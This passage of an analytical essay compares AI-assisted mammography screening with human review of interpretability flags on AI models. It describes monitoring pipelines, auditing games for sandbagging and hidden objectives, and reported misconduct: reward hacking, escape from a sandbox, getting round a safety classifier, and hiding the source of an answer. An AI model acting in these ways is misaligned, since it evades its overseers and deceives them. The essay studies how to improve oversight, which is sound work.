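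The German radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 (48%) of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts. With the older software, a mark on a mammogram meant cancer less than 1% of the time, and radiologists dismissed nearly all marks. The German radiologists therefore had better reason to take an alert seriously.

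Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist could have noticed some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, and recalled slightly fewer women. The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists used the AI program only for mammograms it tagged as normal. They switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The researchers tested their method with a simulation and a placebo analysis and found no remaining bias, but the method can only correct for what they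 recorded. The study has an author from Vara, the company that makes the AI.

More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. The German gain is therefore less clearly a benefit to patients than the Swedish one.

PRAIM also provides limited evidence on how the "normal" tag might affect readers. Among women whose mammograms had this tag, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women with AI and 25 in 107,164 without it. At the rate found without AI, the AI group would have had about 36. Reassurance from the tag could explain the shortfall, but radiologists using AI recalled these women slightly more often. Because there were so few cancers and radiologists chose when to use the AI, a randomised trial is needed to answer this question.

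### Other recent results

A Spanish study, published by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in March 2026, went further than MASAI by leaving low-risk mammograms without any human reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. According to the abstract in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, detection rose by 15.2%, but recalls rose by 14.8% and did not meet the criterion for non-inferiority. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. Detection and recalls stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, so the same workflow can give different results with different types of imaging.

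MASAI's 29% increase in detection is well above the average. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations and found practically the same detection (a ratio of 1.01) and recalls with AI as with double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled three randomised or paired trials and found a 13% increase in detection, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. Five non-randomised studies averaged a 22% increase, with a much narrower interval. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that confounding would produce this pattern and give the randomised evidence more weight.

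### Why MASAI did better than CADET II

The next table compares the three main studies. The last two rows show the change relative to double reading.

| | CADET II | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Older CAD | Deep learning | Deep learning |
| Who reads | One reader with CAD | One reader, or two for the riskiest 7% | Two readers, at least one with AI |
| When flags appear | During the single reading | Score first, marks last | "Normal" tag first, alert after a normal reading |
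| Preparation | Four days of training | Experienced readers with instructions for using scores and marks | Standard introduction to the product |
| Cancers found | About the same | 29% more | 18% more |
| Women recalled | 15% more | 8% more (may be chance) | 2.5% fewer (may be chance) |

CADET II saved at least as much reading as MASAI, since it replaced two readers with one. The trials differed mainly in cancers found and unnecessary recalls.

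Better software is the most obvious explanation. The older CAD that marked 94% of cancers also marked 64% of healthy women. In Norway, the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of cancers found at screening. Its makers calibrated that score to cover about a tenth of all mammograms. A top score therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by about 9, while a mark from the older CAD multiplied them by 1.5.

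MASAI's workflow depends on this difference. If the Swedish centres had used the older software at its usual threshold and sent every marked mammogram to two readers, about 64% of mammograms would have needed a second reading. That would have cut the number of readings by 18% instead of 44%.

But results also depend on how the software is used. In Scotland, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* compared 17 workflows built on the same AI product. When the AI was used only to send additional cases to a review panel, detection rose by 10.4%, recalls by 11.3% and workload by 6%. When it was used only to replace the second reader in cases where neither the AI nor the first reader found anything suspicious, workload fell by 37% and recalls by 12.2%, with no loss of cancers found by routine reading. Combining the two gave the same gain in detection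 with almost no change in recalls and up to 31% less work. These differences are large for a single product, but most of the workflows were simulations, which assume that readers would behave as they did without AI.

The Scottish panel's decisions also show how much reviewers can rely on information besides the flag. The panel looked at 1,345 flagged cases that human readers had already cleared, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. In more than half of the cases it dismissed, earlier mammograms showed that the suspicious area had not changed. Someone reviewing a flagged AI transcript might likewise need the user's earlier conversations to dismiss a false flag with confidence.

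The comparison arm could matter too. All three studies used double reading as the standard, so the number of readers doesn't explain the differences between them. But double reading led to recalls for 3.4% of women in CADET II and only 1.9% in MASAI. MASAI's Swedish readers may have left more cancers for AI to find because they recalled so few women. Women's ages and the time between screenings also differed between the studies.

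Training seems a weaker explanation, because the readers in CADET II trained for four days and still found no more cancers than double reading did. MASAI's readers may have gained more from months of feedback than from any instructions. The American radiologists also had years of practice with CAD, but they seem mainly to have learned to dismiss the marks.

The trials cannot separate these explanations because CADET II and MASAI differ in software, workflow, readers and patients, and each compared one complete package with double reading. The most defensible conclusion is that the results depend on both software quality and workflow. The software determines how informative a score or flag is, and the workflow determines who sees it, when, and whether anyone else reads the case. By inference from mammography, a better probe would help AI oversight only if reviewers received its flags in a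 form they could use.

To separate the explanations, a trial would need to keep the software fixed and randomise the workflow. For example, one group of radiologists could see MASAI's risk scores without marks, another the marks without scores, and a third both. England began a much larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That would be enough to compare several workflows if the organisers assign women to them at random.

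## What AI developers report about flags on internals in use

AI developers have described their monitoring systems in some detail, but they report far less about the people who receive the flags than mammography trials report about radiologists. Anthropic and OpenAI run detectors on the activations of models in training, mainly to catch misbehaviour by the models themselves. To catch misuse by customers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a language model to examine cases flagged by probes, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*.

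### From a feature to a person at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a search through transcripts from post-training. This later stage of training turns a network that predicts text into an assistant that carries out tasks. The researchers began with a list of worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being in a test, and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task). An automated process built contrasting examples for these concepts, and the researchers used them to find matching features in a sparse autoencoder. They added other features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

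During post-training, the developers periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest value in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A process built on Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character. After another filter for notable or concerning behaviour, people reviewed the most concerning groups.

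A threshold of this kind fixes the number of flags but not their precision. Each feature will flag about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, even if the model never misbehaves. The makers of the software in the Swedish MASAI trial similarly calibrated its top score to cover about a tenth of mammograms. But their software gives each mammogram one score, while Anthropic's method gives each transcript one score per feature. With 20 features (an invented number), the share of ordinary transcripts with at least one flag would be 1% if all the features fired on the same ones, 20% if no two did, and 18% if they fired independently. At 18%, 100,000 transcripts would produce about 18,000 to review, which would take 1,500 hours at five minutes each. This workload is probably why a model sorts the flags before people see them.

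The threshold can also leave most cases of common misconduct unflagged. If 5% of the transcripts in both the calibration set and the new sample contained the same kind of cheating, a feature that detected it perfectly would still flag only a fifth of the cases. Missing that many cancers in breast screening would be unacceptable, because each missed cancer affects a different woman. A developer, however, can often correct the training task that encourages cheating after finding a few examples, and Anthropic did sometimes fix training problems that the flags had revealed.

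Radiologists who used older CAD had to dismiss nearly all of its marks themselves. At Anthropic, Claude does the first round of dismissing, so reviewers should see a higher share of true flags. Judging by the laboratory search experiments, they should then be less likely to overlook the true ones. The disadvantage is that reviewers never see the transcripts Claude wrongly removes. Claude removes whole groups, so a transcript with real misconduct could be removed along with many fictional ones. Claude may also miss the same problems as the Claude model whose transcripts it is sorting. Reading a random sample of the removed groups would reveal some of these errors. Anthropic mentions no such check in its description of the pipeline, and does not say how many transcripts it flagged, removed or passed to people.

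### What a reviewer has to judge

In one flagged episode, the model had to delete files as part of a code change. Because of a bug in the training task, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering emptying them, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

Someone who read this transcript without the flag might well see nothing wrong, since the workaround solved the task and the missing tool was the developers' mistake. Anthropic was still concerned, because rewarding the model for ignoring an implied restriction, when it internally represents doing so as wrong, could in principle teach it to ignore other restrictions. This concern depends heavily on the feature's label being right. If the feature also fires when the model merely has to settle for a clumsy solution, there is much less to worry about. Reviewers have no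 test, comparable to the biopsy a radiologist can order, to confirm whether the model represented emptying the files as wrong.

Two other published episodes are easier to confirm from the text alone. In one, the model searched the file system for the scoring criteria and found them. In the other, it could not complete a task with its tools, so it found a way to run commands outside them. Anthropic selected these examples from many more, so they show that the flags can point to real problems but not how often they do.

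The published illustrations show the relevant passage of each transcript next to information about the feature, including other texts where it is strongest and the words it makes the model more likely to write. If reviewers get the same display, they can check whether the label is reasonable, which a radiologist can't do with a prompt that comes without an explanation. Anthropic does not say what reviewers see or whether they read the transcript before they see the label.

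A feature can also be strongly active when the model behaves well. In one experiment, the researchers took a transcript in which the model had searched for login credentials and artificially strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The model then often refused to continue and called the task unsafe. In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature made misconduct more common, and only a larger one led to refusals. The researchers think these features represent both the forbidden act and its being bad. A transcript in the top 1% for such a feature might therefore show the model refusing an unsafe task.

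### Two tools on the same transcript

A reviewer who doubts a flag can consult a second tool, but the two may conflict. In one programming session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model accepted the decision, then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to switch it on at launch. As it wrote this comment, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active. But the activation verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate, for example with the phrase "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern".

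Anthropic suggests that the two results are consistent because the features tracked getting round a check, while the model did not represent this as wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic came up with the explanation after seeing both results. The descriptions also come from when the classifier first stopped the model, not from when the model wrote the comment. A reviewer who had only the features might have recorded an attempt to deceive, while one who had only the descriptions might have recorded an honest misunderstanding.

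In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer to its task. It submitted the answer without disclosing its source, and at that point both tools indicated awareness of cheating. No concerning feature had been active when it wrote the search, which the researchers take as a sign that the search was an accident. The strength of this evidence depends on how often those features are active when a model breaks such a rule on purpose, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

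Anthropic compared two tools more systematically when it tested whether the model recognises a test without mentioning it. The researchers used transcripts from automated audits, which put the model in staged situations, and excluded any that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They had the verbaliser describe the activations just before each of the model's replies, then graded the descriptions for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of replies and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. The other 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unspoken. In ordinary use of Claude Code inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 replies (0.3%) showed awareness.

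The researchers also built a probe from the average difference in activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe the same situation without announcing one. The probe was "somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated" with the verbaliser's results. The researchers were more confident that the awareness was genuine when both tools clearly flagged the same transcript.

That extra confidence can be justified even when the correlation is weak. Suppose 500 of 100,000 replies involve unspoken awareness. Two tools with independent errors each catch 90% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the rest.

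| | Aware | Not aware | Share aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both tools | 405 | 249 | 62% |
| Flagged by one tool | 90 | 9,452 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by neither | 5 | 89,799 | 0.006% |

The correlation between the two tools' flags is only 0.07, because most of the flags are false and the tools rarely flag the same reply falsely. Yet 62% of the replies that both tools flag are true positives, compared with 8% of the replies that at least one tool flags.

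Rarity probably doesn't fully explain Anthropic's result, though. If the verbaliser were wrong about as rarely in the audits as in Claude Code, awareness would be common in the audits, and a good probe should agree with the verbaliser fairly closely. If awareness were present in 8% of replies, and the verbaliser caught 90% of those with a 0.3% false-flag rate, its correlation with a probe that had the error rates above would be about 0.66. So either the probe is poor, or the verbaliser raises many more false flags on staged scenes than on everyday programming. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness may be more common in high-stakes situations.

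One published example shows why this is hard to resolve. The model was working as an assistant for a fictional credit union, and a user asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts. The model inferred possible suicidal thoughts from the user's remarks about what would happen after their death, and gently offered crisis lines. Its written reasoning treated the user as a person in distress, but the verbaliser described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric". The scene does resemble a test, and the verbaliser, a retrained version of Claude Mythos Preview, may have inferred a test from the scene's content whether or not the model had. The probe's agreement doesn't settle the question, because both tools read the same model's activations and could be responding to how staged the scene is.

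Experiments that change the activations provide some independent evidence. When the researchers suppressed the representations of evaluation awareness in an earlier version of the model, some kinds of misbehaviour in the audits increased modestly. This suggests that the representations affect the model's behaviour on average, but a reviewer can't use it to determine whether a particular flag is right.

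### OpenAI's four layers before a person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, starting with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, before a human response. webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) adds that the reviewers assess conversations and tool use, while the agents analyse transcripts and system records. The system covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It also covers every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

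By the time a case reaches a human responder, several models have probably flagged it as suspicious, and the responder may also receive a written account of what happened. The responder would then be more like the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who received a complete assessment, than like a radiologist checking a mark. Those radiologists usually gave the wrong rating when the suggestion was wrong. This suggests that a fluent but mistaken investigation could mislead a responder more than a probe score alone would.

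OpenAI evaluates the system partly with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of its current internal traffic. Recorded incidents have already been noticed, so they may be easier to detect than the rest. Older mammography software likewise did much better on cancers that readers had found than on those that surfaced between screenings. Audits of current traffic could reveal unnoticed incidents, but if models do the auditing, they may miss the same misconduct that the monitors miss.

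OpenAI also tested the system on a simulation of an incident disclosed in July, in which agents escaped a restricted environment during a cybersecurity test. Webindia123 reports that the system could have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape. That would have been more than 30 hours before the agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene.

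The simulation supports what that claim says about timing. The rest of the claim depends on a responder believing the alert and choosing the right response. Radiologists ignored many correct marks from older software after learning that most marks were false. An urgent alert that has passed several checks deserves more trust, so responders would probably ignore far fewer correct alerts. The simulation included no responders, so it can't be used to estimate how many they would ignore.

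A real case in September provides a little evidence about how people respond to flags. Within 15 minutes, the monitors flagged a model that had reached the live internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and a responder began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning to strengthen its safeguards, so people clearly took the problem seriously. But the three-minute figure doesn't include the time taken to reach a decision. A single success also doesn't show how responders handle false alerts, or true ones that look less alarming.

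### Missing figures on human review

Neither Anthropic's description of its pipeline nor webindia123's report on OpenAI gives the human reviewers' error rate, the rate at which two reviewers agree, the share of flags reviewers dismiss, or the time they spend on each flag.

The share of flags that reviewers dismiss would at least show the conditions in which they have to stay attentive. These conditions can differ greatly: radiologists dismissed nearly all of the older software's marks but only about half of the alerts in the German PRAIM study. The share would be hard to interpret alone, because a reviewer who dismisses 90% of flags may be careless or may have a detector whose flags are correct only 10% of the time.

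Agreement between reviewers matters more here than in radiology because no test like a biopsy can show who was right. If two people independently read the same flagged transcripts and often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong. Reviewers who agree may still be making the same mistake, especially if both saw the label "deception" first, so a fairer test would have one of them read the transcripts without the label. Time per flag would help show whether reviewers read the transcript or rely mainly on the machine's summary.

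These figures also affect how developers judge their models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal deployment among the company's ways of measuring alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. If such a measurement counts misconduct confirmed by reviewers, it will fall when the model improves, but also when reviewers become more reluctant to confirm flags. Registry researchers could distinguish a change in cancer rates from a change in radiologists' decisions because later diagnoses revealed many of the missed cancers.

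Developers could get several of the missing figures from their own records. A review tool can log the time spent and the decision on each flag, and a second reviewer can judge a sample of cases without seeing the first decision. To measure error rates, developers need to put cases with known answers in the queue, as airport screening does, including some with misconduct that the detector missed.

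## Experiments on auditing models with tools that read internals

In an auditing game, researchers create a case with a known answer by training a language model to have a hidden behaviour. Investigators who don't know the behaviour then try to find it, with or without a tool that reads the model's activations. The game resembles a reader study in radiology because it measures what people conclude with the tool's help, although the investigators judge a whole model rather than a single transcript.

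Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Its training data included an invented academic paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

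With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The game also included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often investigators would mistake a harmless model for a harmful one.

### A team that distrusted a correct probe

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "red team" prepared three harmless models and two that sandbagged, or hid their abilities, on some tests. A "blue team" of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using linear probes for deception. They caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

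The table shows how the team handled the probes on four of the models.

| Model | Truth | Probe scores | Team's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | High on many tests | Distrusted the probe and cleared the model |
| Oak | Sandbagging | Uninformative | Discovered this in a check and ignored the probe |
| Baobab | Harmless | High because of a harmless habit of style | Saw the cause but could not correct for it |
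| Maple | Harmless | High because of a poor baseline for comparison | Became more suspicious |

Cedar's scores were more consistently high than any other model's, yet the team reported that it was the only model safe to deploy. Radiologists using older software knew from long experience that most flags were false, whereas the team was unsure whether the probes had learned to detect deception at all. Taylor and colleagues concluded afterwards that looking more closely at which tokens set off each probe could have given the team more confidence in some of the probes.

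Two of the five models were sandbagging, so rarity was no reason to dismiss a flag. At that prevalence, even a weak flag with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the chance of sandbagging from 40% to 67%. But the team could not know the flags' actual likelihood ratio, because nobody had measured the probes' error rates on models like these.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on one correct answer to a test question. A large improvement after this training suggests that the model had been hiding its ability. The team caught Cedar this way, and by the end had judged two of the five models correctly. Of the methods used in these games, this one is the closest to a biopsy, but it is less reliable because some harmless models improved too.

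### AI agents as investigators

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The four versions combine two ways of implanting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

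| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| The same, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| The same, plus many generated settings in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| The same, plus many generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of suspicious conversations | 30.9% |
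| The same, plus "honesty steering" of the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools only exchange text with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or change activations. On the easiest models to audit, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference in a second group, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the two groups with the stronger training against confession. The average effect over all four groups was close to zero, but this includes honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations and lowered the success rate a lot. The other four tools must therefore have raised the rate by about 3 points on average.

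Some tools revealed accurate evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". For example, features from a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests. The agent saw these features but asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating. Honesty steering often made models confess to misconduct they had not been trained for, and the agent then investigated these false leads.

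The summaries in the table come from Petri, a program that puts models through staged conversations. The agent received summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations, much as a reviewer receives flagged transcripts. With these summaries, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. When it had the summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often. Readers of mammograms also detected more of what the software marked and less of what it left unmarked. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the agent was a fairly small language model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use tools better.

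### Audits with an activation verbaliser

The activation verbaliser, which describes activations in ordinary language, did better in one game. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the chocolate-loving model from the game by Marks and colleagues. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. They report that it succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with the verbaliser and in under 3% without it, even with other tools for reading internals. The agent had no access to the model's training data, which earlier successful audits had depended on.

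In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The verbaliser mainly helped the agent connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not help it find many more of them. When the agent could search the data containing the invented paper, searching worked so well that the verbaliser was almost a distraction.

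Several choices may have made the verbaliser look better than it would in a real audit. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had already found signs of the hidden motive, and verbalisers trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals. The old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change favours tools that provide it. Even with these advantages, the agent failed in at least 85% of runs.

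### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

An auditing game shows whether an investigator finds a hidden behaviour, but not whether a tool helps someone understand why a model did something they have already noticed. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests for that understanding by checking whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

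One of the researchers' examples is a programming function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 answers, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. The names had caused the mistake, and a reader could predict the improvement from an explanation that included this cause.

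The researchers collected 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They had already run every edit, so they knew which claims were true. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without a tool that reads Gemma's activations. Two other language models repeated the test. The table gives the AUROC for each.

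| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle, which answers questions about activations | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Activation verbaliser | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the three models, and two of the tools made Gemini much worse. The verbaliser still changed how Opus answered. Opus's accuracy on edits that mattered fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on edits that made no difference rose from 74% to 81%. Its ability to tell the two kinds of edit apart barely changed (d′ was 1.26 without the verbaliser and 1.21 with it), but its threshold for saying that an edit mattered rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Computer messages beside mammograms had a similar effect on lay people.

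In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of people who stream video games but had no name to search for. It used "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer. A human reviewer could easily make the same mistake, because the descriptions were plausible and related to the topic.

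The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. A reviewer who wants to know why a model acted as it did would have to guess the connection or test it by editing the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only behaviour that can be explained by editing the prompt. People most need to read internals when prompt edits can't provide the explanation, for example when they want to learn whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model. The negative result makes success in those cases less likely but doesn't rule it out.

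### Implanted and natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why tools that read activations had helped in several earlier auditing games. Narrow training on a hidden behaviour often leaves a conspicuous trace in the activations, such as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. An investigator can then succeed by looking for whatever seems out of place. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out.

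The training that implants a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make some tools look *worse*. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two published collections of models with implanted behaviours. In one, the models scored 14% lower than the original model on ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. In the other, they used the logit lens, which translates activations partway through a model into the words the model would be most likely to produce from them. The lens revealed more about the hidden behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76 across 19 models, where 1 would be a perfect match).

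A correlation across 19 models doesn't prove that the damage caused the poor readings, because the models' training also differed. But together the two criticisms mean an auditing game can err in either direction. Radiology's experiments with enriched case sets have a similar weakness, though radiologists at least read images of real cancers, while nobody has a large collection of language models with confirmed, naturally occurring hidden goals.

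### People who check AI output with AI help

Most of these investigators were AI agents. The most similar experiments with more human participants gave them AI help in checking a model's output, but no information about its activations.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Paid contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience received CriticGPT's comments, some of which described bugs that did not exist. The contractors could keep, change or delete each comment and add their own. Teams of a contractor and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the contractors filtered out some of the false flags.

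Contractors often deleted the critic's comments but added new ones less often. Perhaps few bugs remained to be found, since the critic caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than contractors did alone. Or perhaps contractors searched less once they had a list to check, as people did in the laboratory search experiments. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare how often people find the bugs the critic missed, with and without its comments.

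In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were more accurate (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Having people decide those sentences and the checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

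The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the checker's verdict, confidence and reasoning, they relied on the checker too much. When they saw only its search results and quoted evidence, they did better on the sentences it got right and no worse on those it got wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that people now judged roughly 85% of the difficult sentences correctly.

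This suggests that reviewers of flagged internals might do better with the passage that triggered a flag than with a label such as "deception". This inference is uncertain because a passage from a transcript may not show whether the model represented its action as deceptive, whereas a web page can settle whether a sentence is true. As people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping and the more directive kinds of help became harmful. A developer who tested a review tool only on beginners could therefore choose the wrong design for experienced staff.

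Wrong advice did less damage in two other studies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But unaided accuracy on these questions was already so low that wrong advice could hardly have reduced it much. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. They followed some wrong recommendations, but gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones.

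### The missing reader study

A search found no experiment that gave people correct and incorrect flags on a model's activations and measured how the flags changed their decisions. The sandbagging game comes closest, but it had a single team and no comparison team without probes, so it can't show whether the probes improved or worsened the team's decisions.

The AuditBench models and the code for running agents on them are public, so researchers already have much of what they would need. Reviewers could judge transcripts from these models and from unaltered ones, sometimes with flags and sometimes without, in random order. Researchers would deliberately include some wrong flags and leave some harmful transcripts unflagged. Ideally, the wrong flags would be real mistakes by a probe or verbaliser, because invented ones might be easier to recognise.

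The number of harmless transcripts needed would probably determine the size of such a study. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 2% of harmless transcripts without flags and 3% with false flags. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,800 independent judgements of harmless transcripts in each condition. With twenty reviewers, each would have to read about 190 harmless transcripts once without flags and once with false flags.

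## Where the comparison between mammograms and model internals holds and where it breaks

Reviewing flagged model internals differs from reading mammograms in several ways. Some differences make a radiology finding less applicable, and others only change which finding is relevant.

### Checking a flag

A radiologist who doubts a mark can look at the marked spot on the mammogram. Reviewers of model internals have to judge a flag by the transcript, or by a description that another model wrote, because they can't see deception in a list of activations.

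Transcripts are hard to check even without flags. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed an AI agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Machine-written descriptions of model internals can also add errors of their own. Anthropic warns that activation verbalisers, which produce such descriptions, "can confabulate".

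Experienced breast readers mostly resisted false marks, probably because they could look at the marked spot and recognise harmless tissue. That reassuring result therefore applies less to people reviewing model internals. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues applies more, because its radiologists received a complete assessment and usually gave the wrong rating when that assessment was wrong.

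Reviewers could also err in the other direction and dismiss a correct flag, because the transcript will look innocent if the model hides its aim well. Even Anthropic's researchers trust a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than what they read from its activations, because they have more experience interpreting text.

In radiology, many errors happen after the reader has found the right spot. Conti, Capetti and colleagues report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that misinterpreting a finding accounts for up to 74% of diagnostic errors in some kinds of imaging. The share could be even higher for people reviewing model internals, who often start from a highlighted passage and mainly have to decide what it means.

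### Finding out who was right

A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. Researchers have no comparable way to check a model's intentions. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector properly. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

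One of their examples is a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit, much as an opossum plays dead without a theory about what the predator believes. A reviewer can't tell which from one summary. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation, for example what the model knows about the monitor, and see whether its behaviour changes.

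Smith and colleagues describe two further problems. Many tests get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scene, where it may only be playing an assigned part. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its output elsewhere may not be a lie.

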